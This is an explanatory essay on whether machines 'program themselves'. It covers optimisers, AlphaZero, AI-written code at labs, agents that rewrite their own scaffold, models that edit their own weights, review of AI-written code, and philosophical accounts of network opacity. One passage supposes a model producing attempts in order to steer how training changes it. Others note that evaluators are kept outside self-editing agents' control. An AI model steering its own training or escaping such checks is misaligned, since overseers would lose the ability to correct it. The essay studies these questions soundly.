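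The problem with this conclusion is that the measure of similarity changes during training, because it depends on the weights, which depend on the data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) points out that the best networks far outperform kernel machines whose similarity measure stays fixed at its random starting point. Training evidently improves the measure, and many researchers would call that learning features. The paper nevertheless sides with Domingos in describing gradient descent as selecting from a space that the architecture fixes. This is true in the sense that a novelist selects from the possible strings of letters, but selection in this sense does not make the result less new.

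Domingos concedes that the formula also differs from an ordinary kernel machine in that its coefficients depend on the new input. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) lists this among the result's limitations. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact version for networks that classify inputs, under a condition on the loss. Domingos's proof also assumes infinitely small updates. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to the larger updates and random batches that engineers use, but they describe the average result over many possible runs, and their assumptions exclude units that replace negative values with zero.

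Even an exact formula for a network's outputs would not describe the steps that compute them. Technical conditions aside, Domingos's theorem also covers Tracr's compressed sorting network, since gradient descent did the compression. That network still appears to sort by working out where each number belongs and moving it there. A network can be a kernel machine under the formula and still run a sorting program, so the theorem is no reason to reject the second premise.

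### What the machine contributed

In the third premise, "the machine" can mean the network or the whole computer. Separate code called the optimiser, not the network itself, changed the network's weights during training. Engineers wrote the optimiser, and they can replace it or switch it off without altering the network. Even Emotional Perception's lawyer accepted in the High Court that a computer program was involved in the training stage.

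The current weights do affect the next update. In the one-weight example, the first update shrank the gradient from −8 to −1.6. But nothing in the network compares possible updates and chooses one.

If "the machine" means the whole computer, the premise is true, because a computer running the optimiser calculated the weights. The conclusion then means only that a computer used one program to produce another, as computers did long before deep learning.

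A spreadsheet does this whenever someone adds a trendline to a chart. For the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), the line with the smallest total squared error is y = 1.5x + 0.33. This formula specifies how the computer turns an x into a y, and the computer calculated 1.5 and 0.33 without anyone typing them in. All three premises hold in the broad senses above, yet few people would say that the spreadsheet had programmed itself. A network with billions of weights is much harder to follow than a line, but the computer plays the same role in calculating those weights.

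Programmers ordinarily write in languages that people can read, and a compiler translates their work into machine code, which the processor runs but most people find very hard to read. The Court of Appeal used this comparison to reject the idea that a program needs a human author. It found no justification for treating instructions created by a computer differently in law from those created by a human, and IPPT reports that the Supreme Court took the same view.

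The comparison is sound on that point, but source code specifies what the machine code should do with any input, and a compiler that changed the results would be faulty. Training examples specify only what the network should do on those examples. The three points above, for instance, do not determine y when x is 100, and the trendline gives a value there because somebody chose to fit a straight line. In a deep network, the output for an unfamiliar input depends on the architecture, the random starting values, the data and the optimiser together, and the engineers may not know what it will be until they run the network.

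In *A General Compiler Capable of Learning*, an early master's thesis at Michigan State University, Arnold proposed a method between compiling and training, in which a compiler would form random programs and test whether they were acceptable. R. M. Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tried something similar at IBM in the summer of 1957. He used an IBM 704 to simulate an imaginary computer called Herman, along with a "Teacher" and a "Learner". According to the abstract of his 1958 paper in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, the learning procedure tried many programs and, for each location in the program, favoured the instruction that had most often accompanied a success.

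Friedberg's machine altered actual instructions, so the result was clearly a program. The method was extremely slow, failing several hundred thousand times before its first success on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. In *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he told the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson that he was about as near to his ultimate goals as someone who notices paper clinging to a comb is to inventing radio. *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959) compared runs with and without scores for individual instructions and found that the scores could help. Nothing indicates in advance whether a random change to an instruction will help, whereas a gradient gives a useful direction for changing every weight at once.

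The Learner, which Friedberg had written, changed Herman's instructions, so even in this literal case of a computer rewriting a program, Herman did not rewrite itself.

### Self-play and a model's own attempts

The word "self" fits AlphaZero better, because DeepMind gave it no human games to learn from. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The weights start at random, so these outputs are useless at first. A search procedure uses them to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. AlphaZero plays both sides of each game this way. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the moves the search explored most, and its estimates closer to the results of the games. This improves the network, which in turn improves later searches.

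The outputs of AlphaZero's network affect which positions it is later trained on and the targets for those positions. Someone who learned chess alone from a rulebook, by playing both sides, could fairly claim to be self-taught, and in that sense AlphaZero taught itself chess. It has a better claim to being self-taught than Arthur Samuel's checkers program, because Samuel supplied the terms for scoring positions, while AlphaZero's network developed its own equivalents. People still wrote the rules, the search, the architecture and the optimiser, and chose winning as the objective.

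Self-play suits chess because the rules determine who won without human judgement. Reinforcement learning on a language model's own attempts depends more on people. The model first learns from human text, people select the problems, and scores from a program or reward model determine which attempts the optimiser makes more likely. The attempts differ because software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. One attempt may contain a method that nobody demonstrated, and training can make the model use that method regularly.

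The network does not select the change to its weights in either case. It would come closer to doing so if it produced certain attempts in order to influence how training altered it. An AI system that edits the code used to train its successor would be programming in a more ordinary sense.

### Growing, training and evolving

Many people who think "programmed" is the wrong word for neural networks say that engineers grow them instead of building them. The comparison with farming describes the division of work fairly well, because engineers choose the data and settings but not the individual weights, much as a farmer chooses the seed, soil and water but not the position of each leaf.

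But a tomato seed already contains the genes for a tomato, and the farmer's care mostly affects how well the plant turns out. Random starting weights contain nothing comparable. The same architecture can be trained to translate or to write computer code, depending on the data, so engineers determine far more about the result than farmers do. Unlike a farmer with a tomato plant, they can also save a copy of the weights every few hours, go back to an earlier copy after a mistake, or merge two trained versions, as the Olmo 3 team did.

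Dog training resembles reinforcement learning in that the trainer rewards a result without specifying the muscle movements that produce it, and the dog may learn something unintended, such as sitting only when it can see the treat. But a dog wants the treat before training starts, while the "reward" in reinforcement learning is a number the optimiser uses in its calculation and is not given to the network. The comparison also leaves out pretraining, in which the optimiser adjusts every weight by an exact amount in response to the text, which a trainer cannot do to the individual connections in a dog's brain.

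Evolution shows that a process without foresight can produce complicated working parts that nobody designed. But it works more like Friedberg's machine than like deep learning. Evolution and Friedberg's machine both try random changes and keep those that succeed, while gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight. Evolution also works on genes, which guide the development of an animal that then learns during its life, whereas gradient descent sets the numbers that produce the behaviour. Anyone who argues that networks will turn out as animals did therefore has to explain why these differences don't matter.

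The word "itself" sounds natural for the plant and the dog because they change through their own processes. A plant keeps growing after the farmer goes home and a dog keeps learning without its trainer, but a network's weights change only while an optimiser is running.

### The readings that survive

"Machines program themselves" is true if it means that a computer calculates the weights and no person picks them, but the same is true of a trendline's coefficients. The claim is more interesting if it means that people can now obtain a program for a task without knowing a method for it. Emotional Perception asked in its written argument how a programmer could write a program "when the solution to the problem is not even understood". Deep learning makes this possible because people can supply examples or a way of scoring attempts and leave the method to the optimiser. It is also fair to say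 that AlphaZero generated its own examples.

The claim that machines "program themselves" is false if it means that the network chose how to change, or that its makers did not determine what it became. Neither is true, even of AlphaZero. People supplied the optimiser and the objective, and they can be asked to justify both, even if they cannot explain the method that training produced.

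## AI systems that write code, including code for AI

The claim that machines program themselves has gained a more literal meaning because language models now write source code, and companies use some of it to build later models. After a model writes code, its scaffold saves the text as a file, runs it, and feeds any error messages back so the model can try again.

Whether this amounts to self-programming depends on what the code changes. A model that writes a payroll program has not programmed itself. It comes closer if it writes the code that engineers use to train or run AI models, and closer still if it edits its own scaffold. A few experimental systems go further and let a model change its own weights by writing training data or even by writing edits to the weights directly.

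### What the laboratories count

Programmers already use these tools widely to write ordinary software. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. It reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase, in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure counts only lines merged to production. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because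 its records miss some of Claude's work and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

The number of lines written is a poor measure of who made the important decisions, because a line that defines a model's loss counts the same as one that labels a button. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, which the company suspects is also too high. Both the figures and the caveats come from Anthropic, which is assessing its own product.

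The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* can be misread because "its own" could mean Anthropic's code, which is what the company measured, or Claude's. Anthropic's code includes the software behind its website and the software that trains its models, but these lines of code are separate from the models' weights. Even if Claude wrote every line of the training code, an optimiser would still calculate the next Claude's weights.

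According to Anthropic, people can now supply a goal without supplying the method. In one project, two researchers and then a group of Claude-based agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the percentage they closed of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. The researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

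Choosing what to try next seems to be harder for the models. Anthropic asked various models to propose the next step at 129 moments in research sessions when a person had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of each session, rated the proposal from Anthropic's best model above the person's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. These cases favour the models because the person had chosen poorly in every one. At 127 moments when the person had chosen well, Claude rated the models' proposals higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

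### Code that trains and runs models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has improved code used to train the models it runs on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs. Language models write modified versions of the program, and the evaluator scores them. The system stores the best correct versions in a database and uses them in the next round of prompts.

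Friedberg's learning machine of the 1950s also kept whatever had succeeded, but it changed instructions at random. AlphaEvolve's changes come from models trained on a lot of working code, so a much larger share of them is worth testing.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses. The routine ran 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the routine took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can run.

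People normally write the training procedure in deep learning and the machine sets the weights, but in another experiment AlphaEvolve redesigned much of a gradient-based training procedure itself. Starting from a bare outline of a program, it changed the optimiser, the loss function and the way the initial weights were set. The resulting procedure found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known until then, which dated from 1969. AlphaEvolve could not change the evaluator that determined whether its changes, including those to the loss function, were improvements.

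A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said there that one proposed circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source counterpart, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

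Andrej Karpathy, who coined the phrase "Software 2.0", had a coding agent try to improve the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, according to Fortune (2026). The same changes made a somewhat larger model train 11 per cent faster. Anthropic similarly tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is.

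These searches work because a computer can score each attempt quickly and with little computation. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) points out that many proposals for improving a language model each take a full training run to test. The paper's remedy is a second model that predicts how much a proposal would help, with its predictions checked against a small number of real runs.

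### Agents that edit their own scaffold

An agent that can edit code can also edit the code of its own scaffold. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this repeatedly. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for a language-model agent in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and then tests it.

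The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent examines the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and up to 190 more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent, because its descendants may benefit from the change.

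The first agent solved 20 per cent of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. A human engineer could easily have thought of many of the changes, such as letting the agent view selected lines of a file, or having it make several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best.

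The gain of 30 percentage points is far too large to be explained by chance. Choosing the best of many agents by a noisy score does make the winner look better than it is, but chance moves a score on 200 tasks by only about 3.5 points. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, which was not used in that run.

The system changed its scaffold, while the model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues later tested the first and final scaffolds with other models. The share of tasks solved rose from 19 to 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only from 23 to 33 per cent with o3-mini, an OpenAI model. The rewritten code helped both, but how much it helped depended heavily on the model's weights, which the agent could not change. The benchmark and the rules for keeping agents in the archive and choosing parents also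 stayed fixed, so the agent could not change what counted as a better agent.

Even so, this is self-programming in a stronger sense than training is. Friedberg's Learner rewrote a program for a separate simulated machine, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite copies of the code they are running. A better agent may then make better changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the first agent make every change. Scores improved in the early rounds, but the gains then tapered off.

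Later systems leave less of the process fixed. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the code that an agent can rewrite includes the procedure for generating modifications. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole family lines of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task.

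### Models that change their own weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that gives a model some control over how the optimiser changes it, which a network does not have in ordinary training. The model writes a "self-edit", which consists of training data and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. Ordinary software then fine-tunes the model on the self-edit.

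In the main experiment, the model reads a short factual passage and lists statements that follow from it. The software fine-tunes the model on this list, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. The model writes five lists for each passage. The one that leads to the best answers becomes an example for a second kind of fine-tuning, which teaches the model to write similar lists. The team ran two rounds of this, with 50 passages each, on a model with 7 billion weights.

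| What the model trained on | Correct answers after one passage | Correct answers after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own statements, before learning to write better ones | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own statements, after learning to write better ones (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

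Training on the passage alone made almost no difference. Having the model restate the material accounts for a little under half of SEAL's improvement over the passage alone in the first column and about three-quarters in the second. The rest came from learning to write better statements.

A second experiment used visual puzzles from a benchmark called ARC. The model chose from a menu of options, such as rotating the example grids or training for longer. Of its 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5 per cent) led to a correct answer, against 8 (20 per cent) before it had learned to choose. The test was small, with eight puzzles and five self-edits for each, and favourable, because the team had selected puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

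SEAL's model influences its own weights through the material it writes, but gradient descent still calculates the change. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, whereas SEAL restricts it to data and settings for a fixed update procedure. People supplied the passages, as well as the questions and answers used to judge the self-edits. The model could not keep learning this way indefinitely, because its performance on earlier passages gradually declined as it took in new ones.

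Two 2026 preprints report that models can do without gradient descent. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a model with 27 billion weights had access to those weights, its graded answers and the means to run itself. It diagnosed a failure and edited the weights its diagnosis implicated, which raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent of the same size that searched its own records and found a habit that was wasting about a third of its steps. It traced the habit to one direction inside the network, a pattern across many units, and weakened it with a rank-one change to one layer. A rank-one change multiplies one column of numbers by one row and adds the result to a grid of weights. In a grid of 5,000 by 5,000, it can alter all 25 million weights, but 10,000 numbers describe it completely. The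 agent also tested other edits and rejected them. Smaller models did not find an edit that lasted.

If other groups can reproduce these results, a network will have chosen a change to its own weights. It would still have started from weights that gradient descent produced, and in the first study it relied on external grades. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) notes that models trained repeatedly on their own output can drift, which is a reason to keep such a check outside the model's control. Its method accepts an edit only if the edit passes a fixed test of problems that the editing model never sees.

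### Unread code and uninterpreted weights

Engineers can lack an understanding of their own system because its trained weights are hard to interpret, or because AI models can write its code faster than people can read it. A programmer who does read a line of source code can usually work out what it does.

AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Google DeepMind sees an advantage in the rule being human-readable code, which is easier to interpret, debug and predict than a network's weights.

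Those advantages depend on someone reading the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can examine before the company accepts it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

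The number of pull requests roughly tripled from early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. A person left a written review comment on about 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. People approved about half without comment, both before and after. Some of these reviewers may have read the code carefully and had nothing to say, so these figures measure visible review rather than understanding.

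Developers did not undo merged changes more often than before. AI-authored pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to pass human review than other work by the same developers, which suggests that reviewers were not simply approving them without scrutiny. He and colleagues caution that their measures of quality miss many defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually well suited to AI tools.

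Research on whether developers understand AI-written code is mixed. A study by Martin-Lopez and others, cited by He and colleagues, found that developers who used AI assistants had a weaker understanding of their code and less sense of ownership. He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment by Borg and others, in which code written with AI was no harder for other developers to build on later. Both findings can be true, because a developer may understand a newly finished program poorly even if it is clear enough for someone else to learn. At Anthropic, many staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, judged partly by whether another engineer can understand it. One employee nevertheless described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

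Companies are filling the gap in review with more AI. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they merge, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. But the reviewer is itself a neural network. Engineers can read its comments as easily as the code, but they can't read the computation in its weights that led it to object to one change and pass another.

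## What it would mean to understand a trained network

Engineers can truthfully say either that they know exactly how a language model works or that nobody does, depending on what they mean. An engineer who says she knows may be thinking of the training code she can read and the weights she can print out, while one who says nobody knows may be thinking of the steps between a question and its answer. Robin Hill and Matt Welsh talked past each other in roughly this way when they argued about whether deep learning is a black box.

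### Six kinds of understanding

People use "understanding a network" for at least six different abilities.

| Kind of understanding | What a person who has it can do |
|---|---|
| Access | Read any weight or activation in the network |
| Recipe | Build another network of the same kind |
| Prediction | Say what the network will do before running it |
| Mechanism | Describe the steps by which it reached a given output |
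| Origin | Explain why training produced those steps and not others |
| Control | Change a chosen behaviour reliably without spoiling the rest |

These abilities help one another. Researchers with access, for example, can search for mechanisms. But someone can have any one of these abilities without the others.

Anyone can download Olmo 3 and look up the ten-millionth number in its thirtieth layer. Someone with only this access does not know how its developers trained it or how it will reply to a greeting. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, copy and manipulate everything inside a language model, which nobody can do with a brain. The paper still calls the study of these internals "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have many results but no agreed framework for them.

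A student on a deep-learning course can write a program that trains a network to read handwritten digits without ever looking at the weights it produces. She knows how the network was trained, but if it mistakes a particular 4 for a 9, she can say only that training made such mistakes rare.

Regular users of a chatbot can often predict from experience which requests it will refuse and what tone it will take, although they have never seen its weights. A person who has the weights can also run a copy of the model to see what it will do, but only for prompts that somebody has thought to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Average performance is easier to forecast than particular skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step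 by step, rather than gradually as the models grew.

Someone can know how a machine works without being able to predict what it will do or tell how it came to work that way. Deep Blue's builders knew how it worked but could not predict its next move. Someone who finds the weights 3 and 0.5 in the network y = w₁ × w₂ × x can see how it turns x into 1.5x, but not which random starting values led training to those weights.

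Understanding a mechanism also requires a description at a useful level. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. A person who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and an answer about quantum fields would not help even if it were correct. A complete list of a network's multiplications would likewise be correct but unhelpful.

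A person can know where a model's behaviour came from without knowing the mechanism that produces it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and gave lower estimates for patients who also had asthma. Hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died, and the model had learned this real pattern from the records. This explanation doesn't require tracing the model's weights. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive.

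Control can also come without the rest. A business can use the maker's website to fine-tune a chatbot so that it always answers in formal French, without seeing any of its weights. In other cases, control comes with partial knowledge of the mechanism. In late 2024, many language models would answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and defend the answer if asked. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined a small model that made this mistake. They had already collected the text that most strongly activated each unit and used another model to summarise it in English. When the small model processed the word "bigger", some of the strongest activations came from units associated with the September 11 attacks, other dates and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right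 answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky saw the demonstration and applauded it, but noted that the same repair would be trivial in a five-line program. The experiment let the researchers control one mistake and gave them a good clue to its cause, but it did not show how the model compares two numbers when it answers correctly.

### How philosophers define opacity

Philosophers usually define what is missing when someone fails to understand a system. Many start from a 2009 paper on computer simulations by Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science. He called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on what the person is trying to know. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

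Whether a trained network is essentially opaque to human beings depends on which elements of its computation are relevant, and Humphreys's definition does not settle that. Olmo 3 performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, or about 32 billion. A person who did one every second without stopping would need about a thousand years to work out the next token. If every multiplication is relevant, the model is essentially opaque to us and no discovery will change that. But if a few dozen larger steps are enough to explain an answer, the model is opaque only until someone finds those steps.

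In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its system secret, the people affected may lack the training to read code, or the system may be too large and too unlike human reasoning for even an expert to follow. Publishing the code can remove the secrecy, and education can help people read it, but neither makes the system simpler.

Lipton looked for the opposite of opacity, transparency, and found that researchers were using the word for three different properties:

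- A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The network y = 1.5x passes this test easily.
- A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Deep Blue's weights did, because each applied to a feature of the position that a person had defined.
- A model has algorithmic transparency if people understand the learning procedure well enough to know, for example, that it will settle on a single solution. They can prove this when they fit a straight line to data, but not when they train a deep network.

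Lipton used these distinctions to argue that simple kinds of model are not always easier to understand than neural networks. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and one with thousands of branches may be harder to grasp than a small network. Even a weight in a simple sum can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has information about old age, infancy and weak immune systems. Lipton added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. He classed the explanations people give for their decisions as "post-hoc", because they can be useful without describing how the brain reached the decision.

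Researchers still use Lipton's terms, though not always in his sense. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, in line with Lipton's definition. But it uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that a model's path from input to output is open to scrutiny. Lipton applied the term to the training procedure, so a model could be transparent in one sense and not the other.

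The philosopher Kathleen Creel proposed a different list of three kinds of transparency in 2020. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the whole system carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. Lipton's list leaves out this last kind of knowledge, which can be needed because a processor fault can change a result even when people understand the algorithm and the code perfectly.

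Florian Boge, another philosopher of science, argued in 2022 that the opacity of deep learning has two dimensions, one concerning how the system works and learns and the other concerning what it has learned. Scientists who simulate the weather may be unable to follow every step of the calculation, but they wrote down the equations for air and heat and know what the numbers refer to. Chemists might train a network that successfully predicts which molecules kill bacteria without knowing what property of the molecules it responds to, so they would lack a concept to explain the prediction.

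### A microprocessor as a test case

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether full access to a system and complete freedom to experiment on it are enough to reveal how it works. The test used a chip that people already understood, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An almost identical version ran Atari's games console. A team of enthusiasts had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) connect. Their simulation reproduces the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run old video games, and generates about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

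Electrical engineers explain such a chip in layers. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the part that carries it out. For an addition, that part is an adder, which is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how much of this explanation standard neuroscience methods would recover from the simulation.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the same to the chip, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether it could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. These 385 transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that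 one game happened to need while starting up and another did not, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specifically a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

Recording the chip's activity also produced false leads. Jonas and Kording picked out five of the transistors that switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none had a direct connection with brightness. Another method condensed the activity of the whole chip into six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but the patterns didn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

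Jonas and Kording had access to every transistor, could disable any of them, and could run the chip to see what it would do, but none of this showed them how it worked. Students learn how the chip works from textbooks, so the results are evidence against the methods, not evidence that people can't understand the mechanism. The test was hard in some respects. The simulation covered only the start of three games, and Jonas and Kording thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation.

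Researchers who study trained networks can do this more easily because they choose the inputs. But they have no textbook to check their explanations against, and they cannot assume that a network has parts like adders. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises the same doubt about the brain. People can describe a chip one module at a time because its designers built it from modules, but nobody knows whether a brain can also be summarized as a hierarchy of modules.

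### The case for understanding the recipe

Kording and Timothy Lillicrap, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, later asked what people should try to understand instead. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that the recipe for a network offers the best understanding for now. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Teachers explain these lines to students, and engineers adapt them to new problems. After training, the network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

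Lillicrap and Kording expect this difference to last because they think meaningful understanding requires a short description. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, despite many attempts to explain the game in instructional books. The visible world is even harder to summarise. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that uses them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. People could not read even the compressed versions.

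Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording think this is a poor guide to networks because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable, while each cell in a brain may be unique. They do not claim that a simple summary is always impossible, and some large networks have one. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a network of 5,000 units whose activity at any moment can be summarised by six numbers. But that network is linear, and its connections force it to behave this simply.

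Their argument is also practical. A person who has only the trained weights can use them for little beyond the task they already perform, while someone who knows the architecture, the loss and the learning rule can change these to build something new.

One objection is that a system can use a mass of facts in a simple way even if nobody can compress them. A telephone directory with a million entries has no short summary, but anyone can learn to look up a number. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this when they suggest that how a brain turns data into computation may be understandable even if the data are not. Their argument therefore applies better to everything a network has stored than to the steps by which it uses that information.

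The architecture and loss function are also the same for every output, so they don't explain why a bank's network refused a particular loan instead of approving it. An applicant who wants to know the reason needs an explanation of the mechanism that produced that refusal, which may be short even if a description of the whole network would be very long.

Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding standard for understanding a trained network. People would need an intermediate language in which they could write a network for image recognition or Go without training it. Four years later, Lindner and colleagues' compiler did something like this for very small tasks, but nobody has come close to doing it for Go.

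Engineers may not understand even the training procedure. Lillicrap and Kording write that "we undeniably understand these lines of code". A reader can follow what each line tells the computer to do, but Lipton had written three years earlier that researchers did not understand how the training methods work and could not guarantee in advance that these would succeed on a new problem.

### The alchemy dispute

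This doubt led to a public quarrel in December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, said machine learning had become alchemy as he accepted an award with Benjamin Recht for a paper they had published ten years earlier. He credited the alchemists with metallurgy, dyes and better glassmaking, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but he wanted methods based on tested knowledge for systems that affect health care or public debate.

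Rahimi described an engineer whose training runs suddenly stopped working, with the error rate rising from under 25 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Another team had changed how some underlying software rounded numbers. This was a failure of Creel's run transparency, because the change affected how the machine ran the engineer's algorithm, not the algorithm itself. Rahimi also discussed batch normalisation, a widely used technique that rescales the numbers passing between layers. Engineers used it because it made training faster, but he found the standard explanation for the speed-up empty.

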